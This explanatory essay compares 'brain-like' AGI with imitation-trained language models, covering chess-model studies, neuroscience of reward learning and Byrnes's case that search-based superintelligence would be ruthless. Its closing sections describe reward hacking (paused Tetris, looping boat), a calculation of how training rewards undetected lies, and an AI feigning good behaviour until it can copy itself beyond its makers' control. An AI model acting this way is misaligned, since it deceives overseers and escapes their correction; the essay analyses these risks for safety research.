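# Would a general AI be an artificial brain or an imitator of human behaviour?

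## Two pictures of a general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can solve unfamiliar problems in most fields as a capable person can, inventing new methods where needed. Researchers disagree about how such a system would work. Some expect an artificial brain that learns from its own experience, forms its own goals and plans towards them. Others expect AGI to develop from today's language models, the systems behind chatbots, which gain much of their skill by learning to reproduce what people write. Still others think AI will remain a set of tools, each good at the jobs its makers prepared it for. People base their forecasts of what a future AI will do on how they think it will work, so disagreements about how it will work lead to disagreements about whether it will be safe.

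Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, a foundation in California, has developed the artificial-brain view furthest. He gave a compact version of it in his 2022 *Response to Blake Richards*, after Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, had discussed general AI on a podcast. Both men think an AI could do anything a human brain can do. Byrnes traced their disagreement to people using the same words for two different mental images.

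In the first picture, an AI is a system that engineers train to perform tasks they have chosen. For example, DeepMind trained AlphaFold to predict the shape a protein folds into, and users apply it to that task. In this picture, a more general AI is one that can perform more tasks.

In the second picture, a general AI is more like a very able new colleague. If it is asked to fold proteins and does not know how, it downloads AlphaFold. If nobody has invented AlphaFold yet, it starts reading the papers and textbooks and works on inventing it. It is general because it can acquire skills it lacks. Richards had doubted that any one system would ever fold proteins, manage traffic, make new materials and chat about a grandmother's visit. Byrnes answered by putting "building a system for" in front of each item, which makes the list look much less impossible.

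Byrnes doesn't claim that there is a sharp line between the two pictures, only that some possible systems would clearly fit the second. A reader of his post questioned this distinction. Given a viral gene, the reader wrote, GPT could already name the software for working out what its protein does and explain how to run it; the only step it couldn't do was run the software itself. Language models have since learned to do that. Byrnes replied at the time that a language model might well share some features of the second picture, and that whether it is called "general" doesn't affect the dangers of a system that has all of them. That seems right as far as it goes, and it means that one has to know how a real system acquired its abilities, not just what it is called, to tell which picture it fits.

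### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. Its training has two stages. In the first, pretraining, developers feed it a vast body of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the actual token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred, so confident mistakes receive large penalties.

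Repeating this process over a large part of everything people have written produces a base model. To generate text, a program draws a token from the model's predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it will finish a half-written recipe or carry on a furious letter in the same angry tone.

The second stage, post-training, turns the model into an assistant. Developers usually start with sample dialogues, which the model learns to predict in the same way as its earlier training data. They then train it to give answers that score well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to predict their preferences. Its prediction is used as the score. A variant replaces the human judges with an AI. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, or RLVR,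 uses tasks that a program can mark, such as a mathematical problem with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests.

Two kinds of learning are at work here. Imitation learning trains a system to produce what a demonstrator would produce in the same situation, and pretraining is imitation learning on a huge scale. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a higher score, and the rule that turns events into the score is the reward function. In their simplest forms the two differ by very little on paper. Write π(*a*|*s*) for the probability that the system takes action *a* in situation *s*, and ∇ for the direction in which to move the network's numbers so as to raise the quantity that follows. Then each step of training moves the numbers along

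- ∇ log π(*a*\*|*s*) in imitation learning, where *a*\* is the action the demonstrator took;
- *r* · ∇ log π(*a*|*s*) in reinforcement learning, where *a* is an action the system itself tried and *r* is the reward that followed.

An imitator trains on a demonstrator's actions, whereas a reinforcement learning system trains on its own, and the result of each action determines how strongly training changes the system. Suppose a schoolbook consistently gives seven times eight as 54. An imitator of that book learns to write 54, but a system rewarded only for correct products will learn 56, provided it tries 56 at some point. Reinforcement learning can therefore surpass any demonstrator, but it has to find the better action by trial first, and it improves only at what the reward function measures.

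Byrnes thinks the first kind of learning has no counterpart in a brain. He argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that pretraining turns an observation directly into a behaviour. When the network sees that the next letter was "a", it becomes more likely to output "a" in that context. A person who watches someone else move learns to predict sights and sounds, which are different from the commands that would move the watcher's own arms. People do copy one another, but on Byrnes's account they do it because they want to, and they can equally want the opposite. You may try skateboarding if somebody you admire takes it up, but you are less likely to if you despise them. A base model doesn't choose in this way, because its training made it reproduce the text.

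Today's language models are trained with both kinds of learning, and researchers disagree about which kind accounts for their abilities. Only the second kind would guide the actions of the future AI that Byrnes describes.

### Four meanings of "artificial brain"

The phrase invites misunderstanding, because it can refer to at least four separate things.

An artificial brain can mean a copy of a particular person's brain. Engineers would scan the brain in enough detail to run it as a program, with that person's memories and character. This is usually called whole brain emulation.

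An "artificial brain" can mean brain-like hardware, such as chips whose circuits exchange brief pulses as nerve cells do. We can infer little about a program from such hardware, because a pulse-based chip could run a program quite unlike a brain and an ordinary data centre could run a brain-like one.

The term "artificial brain" can mean a system that learns and plans by the same general methods as a brain, using whatever code and machines suit its designers.

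Or it can mean human-like drives: hunger, curiosity, the wish for company, shame, affection for one's children.

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compared three routes to AGI: building it from the ground up, basing it loosely on the principles of the human brain, and emulating a whole brain. He called the second route "neuromorphic", which is confusing because engineers ordinarily use that word for brain-like chips.

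Byrnes uses the term "brain-like AGI" for an AI that shares the brain's learning principles. He explicitly excludes whole brain emulation, networks of pulsing artificial neurons, and attempts to rerun evolution. The designers may find the principles by studying brains or discover them independently. His brain-like AGI is a form of machine learning in which a system predicts the results of possible actions and learns from rewards which results to pursue.

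That definition doesn't specify the AI's drives. The learning method and the reward function are separate parts, so builders can change the reward function and keep the learning method. Byrnes's example is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. It learns to play chess when rewarded for winning, but with a different reward it would learn suicide chess, pursuing the opposite aim with the same superhuman skill. He argues that innate circuits play the role of the reward function in people, and that friendship and envy ultimately come from them. The builders of an AGI could give it a similar reward function or an entirely different one. Byrnes also expects that a brain-like AGI would lack human sympathies unless somebody worked out how to build them in, but that claim needs its own argument, since someone could reject it while accepting everything he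 says about learning.

### When two systems behave alike

Even if a language model and an artificial brain both gave excellent answers, the difference between them might matter. The philosopher Ned Block published the classic argument for this in 1981. He argued against the idea, descended from Alan Turing's test, that a machine is intelligent if it can keep up a sensible conversation.

Block imagined a team of people writing down every conversation that could be typed within an hour in which everything one party says makes sense. A machine stores the list. When the examiner types an opening remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with that remark and prints its second line. When the examiner answers, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth. It continues like this until the hour is up. Every reply is sensible because a person chose it in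 advance, but the machine only looks replies up. Block concluded that whatever intelligence it displays belongs to the people who compiled the list, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how it is produced.

Nobody could build Block's machine. Suppose that only ten different words could sensibly come next at each point. A hundred-word conversation would then have 10^100 possible versions, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. This does not affect Block's argument, which needs only a machine that can be coherently described. But a language model has vastly fewer adjustable numbers than there are possible conversations, so it must compute its replies rather than store them one by one. Block's machine shows that good conversation is not enough to identify the mechanism behind it, but gives no reason to think that any existing model is a table.

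An engineer would care more about what happens in the sixty-first minute. The table has no entry for it, so the machine stops, while a person who had been giving the same answers carries on talking. Two systems can agree on every case anyone has tried and still differ on the next one. Predicting where they will differ requires some knowledge of what produces their behaviour, because past agreement alone cannot show it.

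Byrnes applies the point to training. One system might treat people well and continue to do so, while another might treat them well only as long as it benefits from doing so. Raters who see only the behaviour will give both the same marks, so training on those marks reinforces both equally. The difference may never show as long as conditions stay much as they were in training. It would show if one of the systems faced a situation its training never covered, such as a chance to get what it wants at people's expense with no one able to stop it.

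### A chess player and a chess winner

Researchers have built both kinds of system for chess and measured the difference. A chess engine is a program that chooses moves to try to win the game. Stockfish, the best known, searches through possible continuations and scores the positions it reaches. Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, learned by playing against itself.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), by McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg, Siddhartha Sen and Ashton Anderson, describes Maia, a chess program built to predict the move a human will play instead of finding the best move, as chess programs usually do. Maia uses Leela's type of network, trained on games between people on Lichess, a free chess site. It plays the network's first choice, without Leela's search. According to CSSLab (2020), the Toronto research group behind the project, there were nine Maias, one for each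 band of player ratings from 1100 to 1999, and each learned from 12 million games.

The test was to guess the move a player had actually made. The researchers drew 10,000 games for each rating band, or about 500,000 positions. They excluded the first ten half-moves of every game because players know openings by heart. This removed the positions where something like Block's table might have scored well. They also excluded moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

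*Aligning superhuman AI with human behaviour* (2020), a summary of the study, reports that Leela matched at most 46 percent of the human moves. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), a later study of teams that combine Maia with Leela, gives Maia's rate as over 50 percent, in a game with more than 30 legal moves per turn on average. The gap looks modest because many chess moves are forced or obvious. When a player has just lost a knight and can take one back, nearly every human or engine does, so the move gives no clue to what chose it.

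Each Maia predicted human moves best near the rating band it had learned from, while Leela's accuracy hardly changed with the players' ratings. The obvious way to make Stockfish more human is to weaken it until it plays at a person's level, but this made its predictions worse, because a weakened engine makes different mistakes from people. McIlroy-Young and his co-authors tried 15 versions of Stockfish with different limits on how far ahead they could search. For players of almost every strength, including weak ones, the strongest versions predicted best.

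Suppose a player rated 1200 can capture a pawn, but the capture loses the queen three moves later to a quiet reply that few players at that level would notice. Stockfish will leave the pawn alone, which we can predict by asking what wins. Maia will probably take it, and to predict that we need to ask what a player of this rating would do. Asking what wins would give the wrong answer about Maia in exactly the positions where people go wrong, however well it worked elsewhere. *Modeling the Centaur* found most of the human biases it looked for in Maia's moves, including a marked preference for captures and checks.

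Maia was trained on different games from Leela, and it also did without search. A newer project offers a cleaner comparison. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) designed one type of network and used it both to imitate human players and to play strong chess. Trained on human games, it became Maia-3, which matches 57.1 percent of human moves on a test set where the original Maias match 51.6 percent. (The 2020 percentages come from a different test set and are not comparable.) A larger network of the same design, trained on games that Leela had played against itself, raised the Leela engine's rating by more than 100 points. Versions of Leela with such networks then beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments.

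That second network also learned by imitation, as Maia-3 did. It learned to predict the moves that Leela's search had chosen, rather than discovering good moves by trial and reward. But Leela's search was built to win, so "what wins?" remains the better guide to the network's play. A forecaster who knows that a system learned by imitation therefore also needs to know whom or what it imitated.

Language models learn mostly from people, and they seem to pick up human chess along with everything else. In the comparison that Monroe and colleagues report, GPT-3.5, one of OpenAI's older general-purpose language models, matched 53.7 percent of human moves, more than the original Maias or their successor, Maia-2. Unlike those two, it had the advantage of being given the earlier moves of each game.

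*Matilda* (2026), a study of individual playing styles in chess, calls Maia-3 the most accurate predictor of human moves so far, yet Maia-3 still misses more than four moves in ten. Some of those misses are unavoidable, because two players with the same rating will often choose different moves in the same position.

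## How a brain-like AI would learn and choose

Leela's goal, winning the game, is easy to state because its makers chose it. A brain-like AI would also choose actions by their expected results, but it would learn most of its goals, so nobody would have to list the results it wanted. Byrnes bases his account of how the AI would learn its goals on a claim about which parts of the human brain learn and which parts train them.

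### The part that learns and the part that steers

Byrnes presents the model in a series of posts, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, which he began in 2022 and was still revising in 2026. He divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem consists of the cortex (the folded outer layer), the striatum (a structure beneath it that helps select actions), the amygdala and the cerebellum. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, at the base of the brain.

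According to *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the second post of the series, the learning part's first outputs are no more useful to the animal than random ones, and they improve only through learning during the animal's life. A neural network filled with random numbers starts the same way. This claim is narrower than the old idea of the mind as a blank slate, since genes still supply the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and the speed at which each region learns, though not the content.

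Genes lay down the steering part's circuits, which work from birth and run reactions such as goosebumps in the cold. In mice, one brainstem circuit detects a dark shape expanding overhead, usually a bird, and connects directly to another that makes the mouse run. The steering part also trains the learning part, partly by sending it reward signals. According to *Two subsystems*, the third post, the cortex uses roughly similar learning algorithms in squirrels and people, but a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts in autumn, while a person's rewards high social status. Byrnes admits that this is oversimplified.

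If the visual cortex learns from scratch, that would explain why the mouse doesn't use it to detect birds, even though it is far better at seeing. Genes could not specify in advance which of its neurons will respond to birds, so they could not connect those neurons to the circuit that makes the mouse run. The same difficulty applies to every abstract idea. Natural selection would favour people who wanted many descendants, but genes can't attach a reward to a concept that each brain stores in a different place and that some people never form. Innate circuits can respond only to what they can detect themselves, such as sweetness, warmth or pain. Anything more abstract has to become desirable through learning.

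### How much of the brain learns from scratch?

Byrnes estimates that the learning part makes up more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume, and in *Response to Blake Richards* he wrote "well over 90%". The cortex and striatum make up about 80 percent and the cerebellum about 10, so "about 90" would be safer on these rounded figures. The main dispute, however, is whether those regions begin without useful content, and measuring their volume can't settle that.

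Newborn babies provide one kind of evidence. If the cortex is useless at first, other parts of the brain must produce whatever a newborn does well. Some specialists believe this, including Blumberg and Adolph, who argued in 2023 that the cortex does not control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. But the experiments are hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns copy an adult who sticks out a tongue, since flashing lights and bursts of music also make babies stick theirs out. By three months, a baby has also had about four million waking seconds in which to learn.

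A second argument starts from how similar the cortex looks throughout. The same kind of layered tissue handles vision, hearing, movement, language and planning. One learning algorithm could do all this if each area received different inputs and training signals, much as one type of neural network can learn to produce text, images or music. Byrnes can't see how near-identical tissue could do such different jobs without learning. But the argument depends on the cortex being fairly uniform, and neuroscientists disagree about how uniform it is.

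Byrnes's most specific evidence concerns granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many different combinations. The adult cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, while the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information. Even if the whole genome were devoted to these cells, it would hold less than a fifth of a bit for each, so it can't list every connection separately. He thinks chance settles the fine detail. In fruit flies, the corresponding cells connect differently in genetically identical animals. If the mixing is random, later circuits must learn what each mixture means before they can use it. This is a good argument about those circuits, but it doesn't rule out innate content elsewhere, because a short genetic rule can still generate a large, orderly structure.

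Many researchers put more weight on what is innate. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker think that evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules, and cognitive scientists in Joshua Tenenbaum's school also expect much built-in knowledge. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than clever learning. For example, a colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Byrnes replies that Zador treats the brain as a single system, when the brainstem could produce the colt's first steps while the cortex was still learning.

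That reply doesn't work for innate structure in the cortex itself. In 1963 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that some cells in the visual cortex of kittens responded to lines at particular angles before the kittens had seen any patterns. Byrnes can answer that learning may begin in the womb, where nerve cells are already active. That may be right, but it also makes his hypothesis harder to refute, since almost any early ability could then count as learned.

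Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from using the hypothesis for years and finding that it leads to satisfying explanations. Readers who find those explanations less satisfying have less reason to be confident. He has some outside support from Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, which praises his synthesis, but its author was already sympathetic, having proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specific training signals.

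Engineers could build one component that learns and another that supplies the reward even if the 90 percent figure is wrong. If the cortex contains more innate knowledge than Byrnes thinks, they may have to copy more of it or train their system for longer.

### Actor, critic and world model

Byrnes describes his account in machine learning terms as "actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning". "Model-based" means that the system uses a world model to predict what an action would lead to. The actor proposes what to do, and the critic estimates how well things will go from there. The reward function scores what actually happens.

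On this account, the cortex is both the actor and the world model. The striatum and part of the amygdala act as the critic, and the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the reward. Byrnes does not consider the cerebellum essential, because people can live independently and hold a job without one.

Byrnes uses the term "model-based reinforcement learning" loosely. A child who touches a hot stove learns from the pain, and can afterwards foresee that touching it would hurt and plan to avoid it. For Byrnes, that combination of learning and planning is enough to qualify. Textbook versions usually assume that reward depends only on the situation and the action taken, but he argues that in the brain, just thinking about something can trigger reward.

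### One decision, step by step

Suppose someone sitting downstairs feels cold and thinks of fetching a sweater. Byrnes calls whatever the cortex is doing at a given moment a "thought". This one includes a plan and predictions about where the sweater is and how it will feel. The world model limits which thoughts are possible. For example, a person at a desk in Boston can imagine diving off Madagascar but can't think that it is happening.

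Next, a large set of predictors assesses the thought. Each has learned to predict one signal from the steering part, such as pain, a sweet taste or goosebumps. The most important one estimates the thought's valence, Byrnes's term for how good or bad it is overall. The steering part combines these predictions with its own information about the body and sets the actual valence. It often keeps the estimated valence but can override it. For example, someone who feels sick may find it unpleasant to order a cake for next week, even though they know the nausea will have passed by then.

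If a thought's valence is positive, the thought persists and begins to direct the muscles. If it is negative, the cortex drops the thought and produces another. Byrnes thinks we compare many plans by considering them one at a time, because "I'll go to the gym" and "I'll go to the café" are different patterns in the same neurons and can't be active at once. Rats seem to do this too. When Johnson and Redish (2007) recorded from rats' brains at a fork in a maze, the activity represented places ahead of them, first along one path and then along the other.

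The person now climbs the stairs, which takes half a minute and doesn't make them any warmer. They keep going because the predictors keep giving the plan a good valence. Once the sweater is on, the brainstem detects warmth and sends a signal that no longer depends on the predictors' guesses. If the result is better than predicted, the predictors adjust and will give the idea of fetching the sweater a better valence next time. The cortex also becomes more likely to produce that idea. The world model corrects its mistakes about what the person would see and feel, whether or not the outcome was pleasant.

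Engineers have a standard rule for updating a critic, known as temporal-difference learning:

error = *r* + γ*V*(next state) − *V*(current state)

Here *V*(current state) is the critic's estimate of how well things will go from the current situation, *V*(next state) is its estimate for the situation that follows, and *r* is the reward received on the way. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. A positive error means things are going better than the critic estimated. Training then multiplies the error by a fraction called the learning rate and adds the result to *V*(current state).

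Suppose the current state is the foot of the stairs, with a value of 5, and the next state is the drawer with the sweater in it, with a value of 10. There is no warmth yet, so *r* = 0. If γ = 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of the foot of the stairs rises by 2, to 7. If the drawer's value stays at 10, the next two trips raise it to 8 and then 8.5, and further trips bring it closer to 9. The foot of the stairs becomes attractive because it leads to the drawer, even though there has never been a reward at the foot of the stairs itself.

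The brain appears to compute something like this error. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Dayan and Montague described dopamine-releasing neurons in monkeys that fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, the neurons fired at the signal instead, and stopped firing if the juice did not come. This is more direct evidence for the critic in Byrnes's model than any he offers for the learning-from-scratch hypothesis.

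Byrnes doubts that brains follow the textbook rule exactly. A textbook critic estimates the sum of all future rewards, but he thinks a brain's critic mostly predicts the next definite signal from the steering part, whenever it comes. For example, you don't remember stubbing your toe as twice as bad if it hurt for 40 seconds instead of 20. He doesn't think this difference is part of what makes animals intelligent. He also thinks the brain can often avoid working back slowly from the drawer to the stairs, because the idea of the sweater stays in mind the whole way and the pleasure of wearing it can attach directly to that idea. He considers this shortcut critical to making the learning work in practice.

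### Goals that no one wrote down

People who expect an artificial brain often say it would act from its own internal dynamics. In this design, that phrase has a fairly ordinary meaning.

A brain-like AI's goals would come from its reward history. Byrnes gives the example of eating a slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cream cake, that tasted much better than his brain had predicted. His brain updated its predictions, and two years later he still wanted another slice and was dropping hints before his birthday. His genes don't specify a desire for prinsesstårta, but innate circuits reacted to the taste, and learning turned that reaction into a desire for a particular thing in his world model. He then wanted the cake itself rather than a reward signal. Byrnes likewise argues that a brain-like AGI would not necessarily choose its actions to maximise its future reward.

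Byrnes thinks that even our highest aims start from innate drives. He traces both a hunger striker's hunger and their wish for freedom to these drives, though the striker may feel that the hunger is an animal urge and the wish comes from reason. If you ask why somebody wants freedom, and then why they want whatever freedom brings, the answers must end in something that simply feels good or bad. Byrnes compares this with MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. If its reward were always zero, it would make random moves forever and never come to pursue a goal such as justice. This shows that such a learner needs some reward to acquire goals, but not how closely those goals will resemble the reward. The hunger striker's case suggests that they can differ greatly.

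The system can also form plans that nobody has demonstrated. Imitation learning makes an action more likely because a demonstrator took it, whereas this system keeps a plan if the critic gives its predicted result a high value. The system could still learn a great deal from people. It might read every book on baking and use what it learned to invent a new way of getting cake. The books would improve its world model without making it want what their authors wanted.

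Finally, its values change as it keeps learning. The psychiatrist David Burns was afraid of heights at school but wanted to join the stage crew for a play. His drama teacher had him climb a 12-foot ladder and stand at the top until the fear passed. He was terrified for more than ten minutes, then the fear suddenly vanished and did not come back. Byrnes speculates that an innate circuit eventually shut down the pointless alarm, and that the predictors producing the fear learned from the correction. A brain-like AI that kept learning after its release could change in the same way, so a test of its values in January might be out of date by June.

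A brain-like AI might even consider changing its own reward function. The critic would assess that plan like any other, using its values at the time, and nothing in the design guarantees a low score. So to predict what such an AI will do, we need to know its reward function, its experiences and its beliefs about the world, and to keep that knowledge up to date.

### The same learner with a different reward

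AlphaZero could use the same update rule to learn either chess or suicide chess, in which a player wins by losing all their pieces. Suppose a position has a value of 0, and the next move gives away the player's last piece and ends the game. In chess the reward for this might be −1, so the error is −1, and with a learning rate of 0.5 the value falls to −0.5. In suicide chess the reward is +1, so the value rises to 0.5. Over many games, these differences spread back to earlier positions, until the program trained on chess protects its queen and the one trained on suicide chess tries to give its queen away.

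Byrnes expects AGI developers to have the same freedom. *Two subsystems* suggests that they might give a system an innate drive to predict share prices, increase a company's bank balance or invent a better solar cell. None of these drives would give the AI human sympathies, though that doesn't settle whether it would be ruthless. A drive to do what the supervisor wants sounds safer, but Byrnes says nobody knows how to write one, because "what the supervisor wants" is again a concept somewhere inside the learned world model.

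Byrnes thinks an AGI would need curiosity early on, or it would never learn enough to become intelligent. It would probably also need a push towards useful subjects, such as human language and technology, because with curiosity alone it might spend forever finding patterns in the shapes of clouds. He expects developers could switch curiosity off later, since by then the system would have learned that seeking information helps it achieve its goals.

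A reader of *Response to Blake Richards* objected that whether a system is dangerous depends much more on its architecture than on its reward. Byrnes agreed that one can't predict what a reinforcement learning system will do from its reward function alone, and said that his claims are about brain-like learners in particular. The chess comparison fits that narrower claim because it keeps the learner fixed and changes only the reward.

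### Three related designs

MuZero is the clearest working example of the general scheme. Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind described it in *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* (2020). Unlike AlphaZero, which was given the rules of its games, MuZero learned its own model of what each move would lead to. It uses that model to search through possible continuations and a critic to evaluate the positions it reaches. It matched AlphaZero's strength at Go, chess and shogi, and set new records on a set of Atari games.

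MuZero's model learns only what helps it predict rewards, values and good moves, whereas the cortex, in Byrnes's account, learns to predict all sensory input, useful or not. MuZero also starts training from scratch for each game. A version that has mastered Go has learned nothing about sweaters, for example, and has no mechanism for becoming curious about them.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed something closer to Byrnes's model in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). His design has a fixed "intrinsic cost" module, which measures discomfort much as pain and hunger do, and a trainable critic that predicts future discomfort. An actor looks for the sequence of actions that the world model predicts will keep the cost lowest. The parts correspond closely:

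| Job | The brain, according to Byrnes | MuZero | LeCun's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting what would follow | Cortex | Learned model of the game | World model |
| Proposing what to do | Cortex | Policy network and search | Actor |
| Estimating how well it will go | Striatum and part of the amygdala | Value network | Trainable critic |
| Scoring what happens | Hypothalamus and brainstem | Points or the result of the game | Intrinsic cost |

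LeCun wants to rely on trial and error as little as possible. His world model would learn mainly by watching, and it would predict a summary of what comes next instead of every detail, since nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move. The actor could then improve a plan by calculation inside the model before acting. Byrnes and LeCun disagree most about safety. LeCun thinks well-chosen built-in costs can keep such machines under control, but Byrnes replied in 2023 that the proposal does not solve the problem of giving them safe goals.

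In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue that AI is running short of useful human data. They say it should learn mostly by trial and error, from the results of its own actions, over a continuous life instead of in short, separate conversations. Rewards would come from measurements of the world. A health assistant, for instance, might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and the user's feedback would adjust which measurements counted. Silver and Sutton don't specify brain-like modules, and their agents could start from a language model. Like Byrnes, they think an agent should learn which actions are good from its own experience rather than from human examples.

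### What people have built

As of October 2026, no one has publicly shown an AGI that works the way Byrnes describes. The closest systems reproduce parts of the scheme in limited settings.

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner et al., 2025) presents DreamerV3, an AI with a world model, an actor and a critic. The actor practises in situations that the world model predicts. DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. In the video game Minecraft, it learned to find diamonds without human examples, a task that takes many steps, such as cutting wood and making tools. But its developers trained it separately for each task and supplied the rewards, including one for each new item on the way to a diamond.

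Work on LeCun's proposal has concentrated on the world model. In 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from about 62 hours of recordings of robots. Robot arms guided by its predictions could pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. People gave it each goal as a picture, so it had no drives of its own to learn from. LeCun has since left Meta and founded the company Advanced Machine Intelligence to develop world models. Silver left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build systems that learn from experience.

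Brain research has not yet shown how to build a brain-like AI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes wrote that nobody knew how the cortex works. Researchers had proposed dozens of conflicting theories about its six or so layers, and the simulations based on those theories were toy models with no practical use. In his 2026 revisions, he still treats brain-like AGI as a future technology. His rough guess is that a superintelligent version will arrive in 5 to 25 years, though it could be sooner or later.

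He thinks the task is easier than it looks because engineers need only the brain's learning algorithm, not everything an adult brain has learned. Similarly, the procedure that trains a neural network is short, while the trained network is too complicated for anyone to understand fully. This makes the project more plausible, but we can't infer from it how long people will take to find the algorithm.

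Byrnes also expects little warning before superintelligence. He guesses that once a brain-like system does anything impressive, getting there will take at most about 30 more person-years of work, and that training such a system from scratch might need only a single gaming graphics card. Both figures depend heavily on his view of what the brain computes. If he is right, we can learn little from today's toy models about how close anyone is, so it is hard to check his forecast by watching the field's progress.

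## Whether an artificial brain would be ruthless by default

Developers who can choose an AI's reward function might hope to choose one that makes it care about people. Byrnes thinks that nobody yet knows how to write such a function, and that a superintelligence without one would be ruthless. It would pursue its goals with no regard for people except as means or obstacles. He set out his reasons in February 2026 in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a conversation with an imaginary optimist. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person at nearly all intellectual work.)

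Almost none of the minds we have met, human or language model, are ruthless, so the optimist finds it odd to expect the next one to be. Byrnes agrees that ruthlessness would be very strange in a mind picked at random. But developers look for a mind that can do difficult things, and he thinks how it does them largely determines whether it will be ruthless.

He uses "ruthless" in a strict sense that excludes someone who is kind to friends and cruel to enemies. He grants that an AI could avoid ruthlessness and still treat people callously. His claim could therefore be false even if advanced AI turned out to be very dangerous.

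### The argument in steps

1. An AI that builds up companies or invents new sciences on its own must have some way of finding actions that work, because random actions would almost never achieve such things.
2. Only two ways work in practice. An AI can imitate what skilled people do, or it can want certain results and search for actions that will bring them about.
3. A brain-like AGI relies on search.
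4. Search looks for whatever actions best satisfy the objective, including actions that the AI's makers would hate but forgot to rule out.
5. So a brain-like AGI will be ruthless, unless somebody invents a technique that prevents it.

A consequentialist AI chooses by searching for results. The term is unrelated to the ethical theory of the same name. Byrnes exempts imitators from the argument because the people they copy are mostly not ruthless.

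It is hard to deny that impressive results need an explanation. The claim that only imitation and search can explain them matters for Byrnes's wider conclusion that a superintelligence of any design will be ruthless. It matters much less for a brain-like AGI, which by definition plans and learns from rewards. The argument that this kind of AI will be ruthless depends almost entirely on the fourth premise, that search will exploit any gap in its objective, and on the claim that nobody knows how to write an objective without dangerous gaps.

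Several readers objected that people plan how to get what they want, and have built a civilisation that way, yet most of them aren't ruthless. Byrnes answers that people would be ruthless too if evolution hadn't given them social instincts, and that AI developers would have to build in something similar on purpose. His argument therefore needs evidence that search exploits gaps when nothing special prevents it, and a reason to think that human kindness depends on something special.

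### Two games and a lie

Specification gaming is AI researchers' term for when a system satisfies the letter of its objective in a way its makers didn't intend. DeepMind published a collection of cases in 2020, two of which involve simple games.

PlayFun was a program that played Nintendo games by searching for button presses that would raise a score. In Tetris, falling blocks pile up until the player runs out of room and loses. PlayFun stacked them badly, and just before it would have lost, it paused the game and left it paused. (Strictly speaking, it planned by search and did not learn from rewards as it played.)

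The other case is a reinforcement learner that OpenAI trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high-scoring boat would also race well. Instead, the learner found a lagoon where the boat could circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. The boat crashed into others, caught fire and never finished the race, but it outscored human players.

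Neither program had any concept of what its makers meant, so its behaviour didn't come from dislike or misunderstanding. These cases support the claim that search will use a loophole if it finds one. They can't be used to estimate how often that happens, because a collection of failures leaves out the systems that behaved as intended. Byrnes adds that people who worked on reinforcement learning in the 2010s will recognise the pattern from their own experience.

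He thinks the same process can make a harmless-sounding objective dangerous. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes a drive to make the human's happiness as probable as possible, which forcibly drugging the human might achieve. Similarly, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

A small calculation shows how the second change could happen. Suppose a successful lie gains the AI 1 point, developers take away 10 points whenever they catch it lying, and telling the truth earns nothing. If *p* is the chance of being caught, the average reward for a lie is

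(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 10 = 1 − 11*p*

This is positive whenever *p* is below 1/11, or about 9 percent. Training will therefore discourage lies that developers usually catch and encourage those they usually miss. A penalty of 100 points lowers the threshold to about 1 percent but doesn't remove it, so an AI that can judge when it will be caught still earns more points than one that never lies.

### Why developers can't simply fix the reward

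The makers of the racing boat could see what had gone wrong and reward it for progress round the course instead. Developers usually work this way, watching for bad behaviour, then changing the reward and training the system again. Byrnes expects this to stop working once an AI can foresee that misbehaving too early would get it corrected. It could then behave well until it had a chance to copy itself out of its makers' control, and they would learn of the problem too late. He thinks developers should still set traps that appear to offer such a chance, but he expects a clever AI to recognise many of them.

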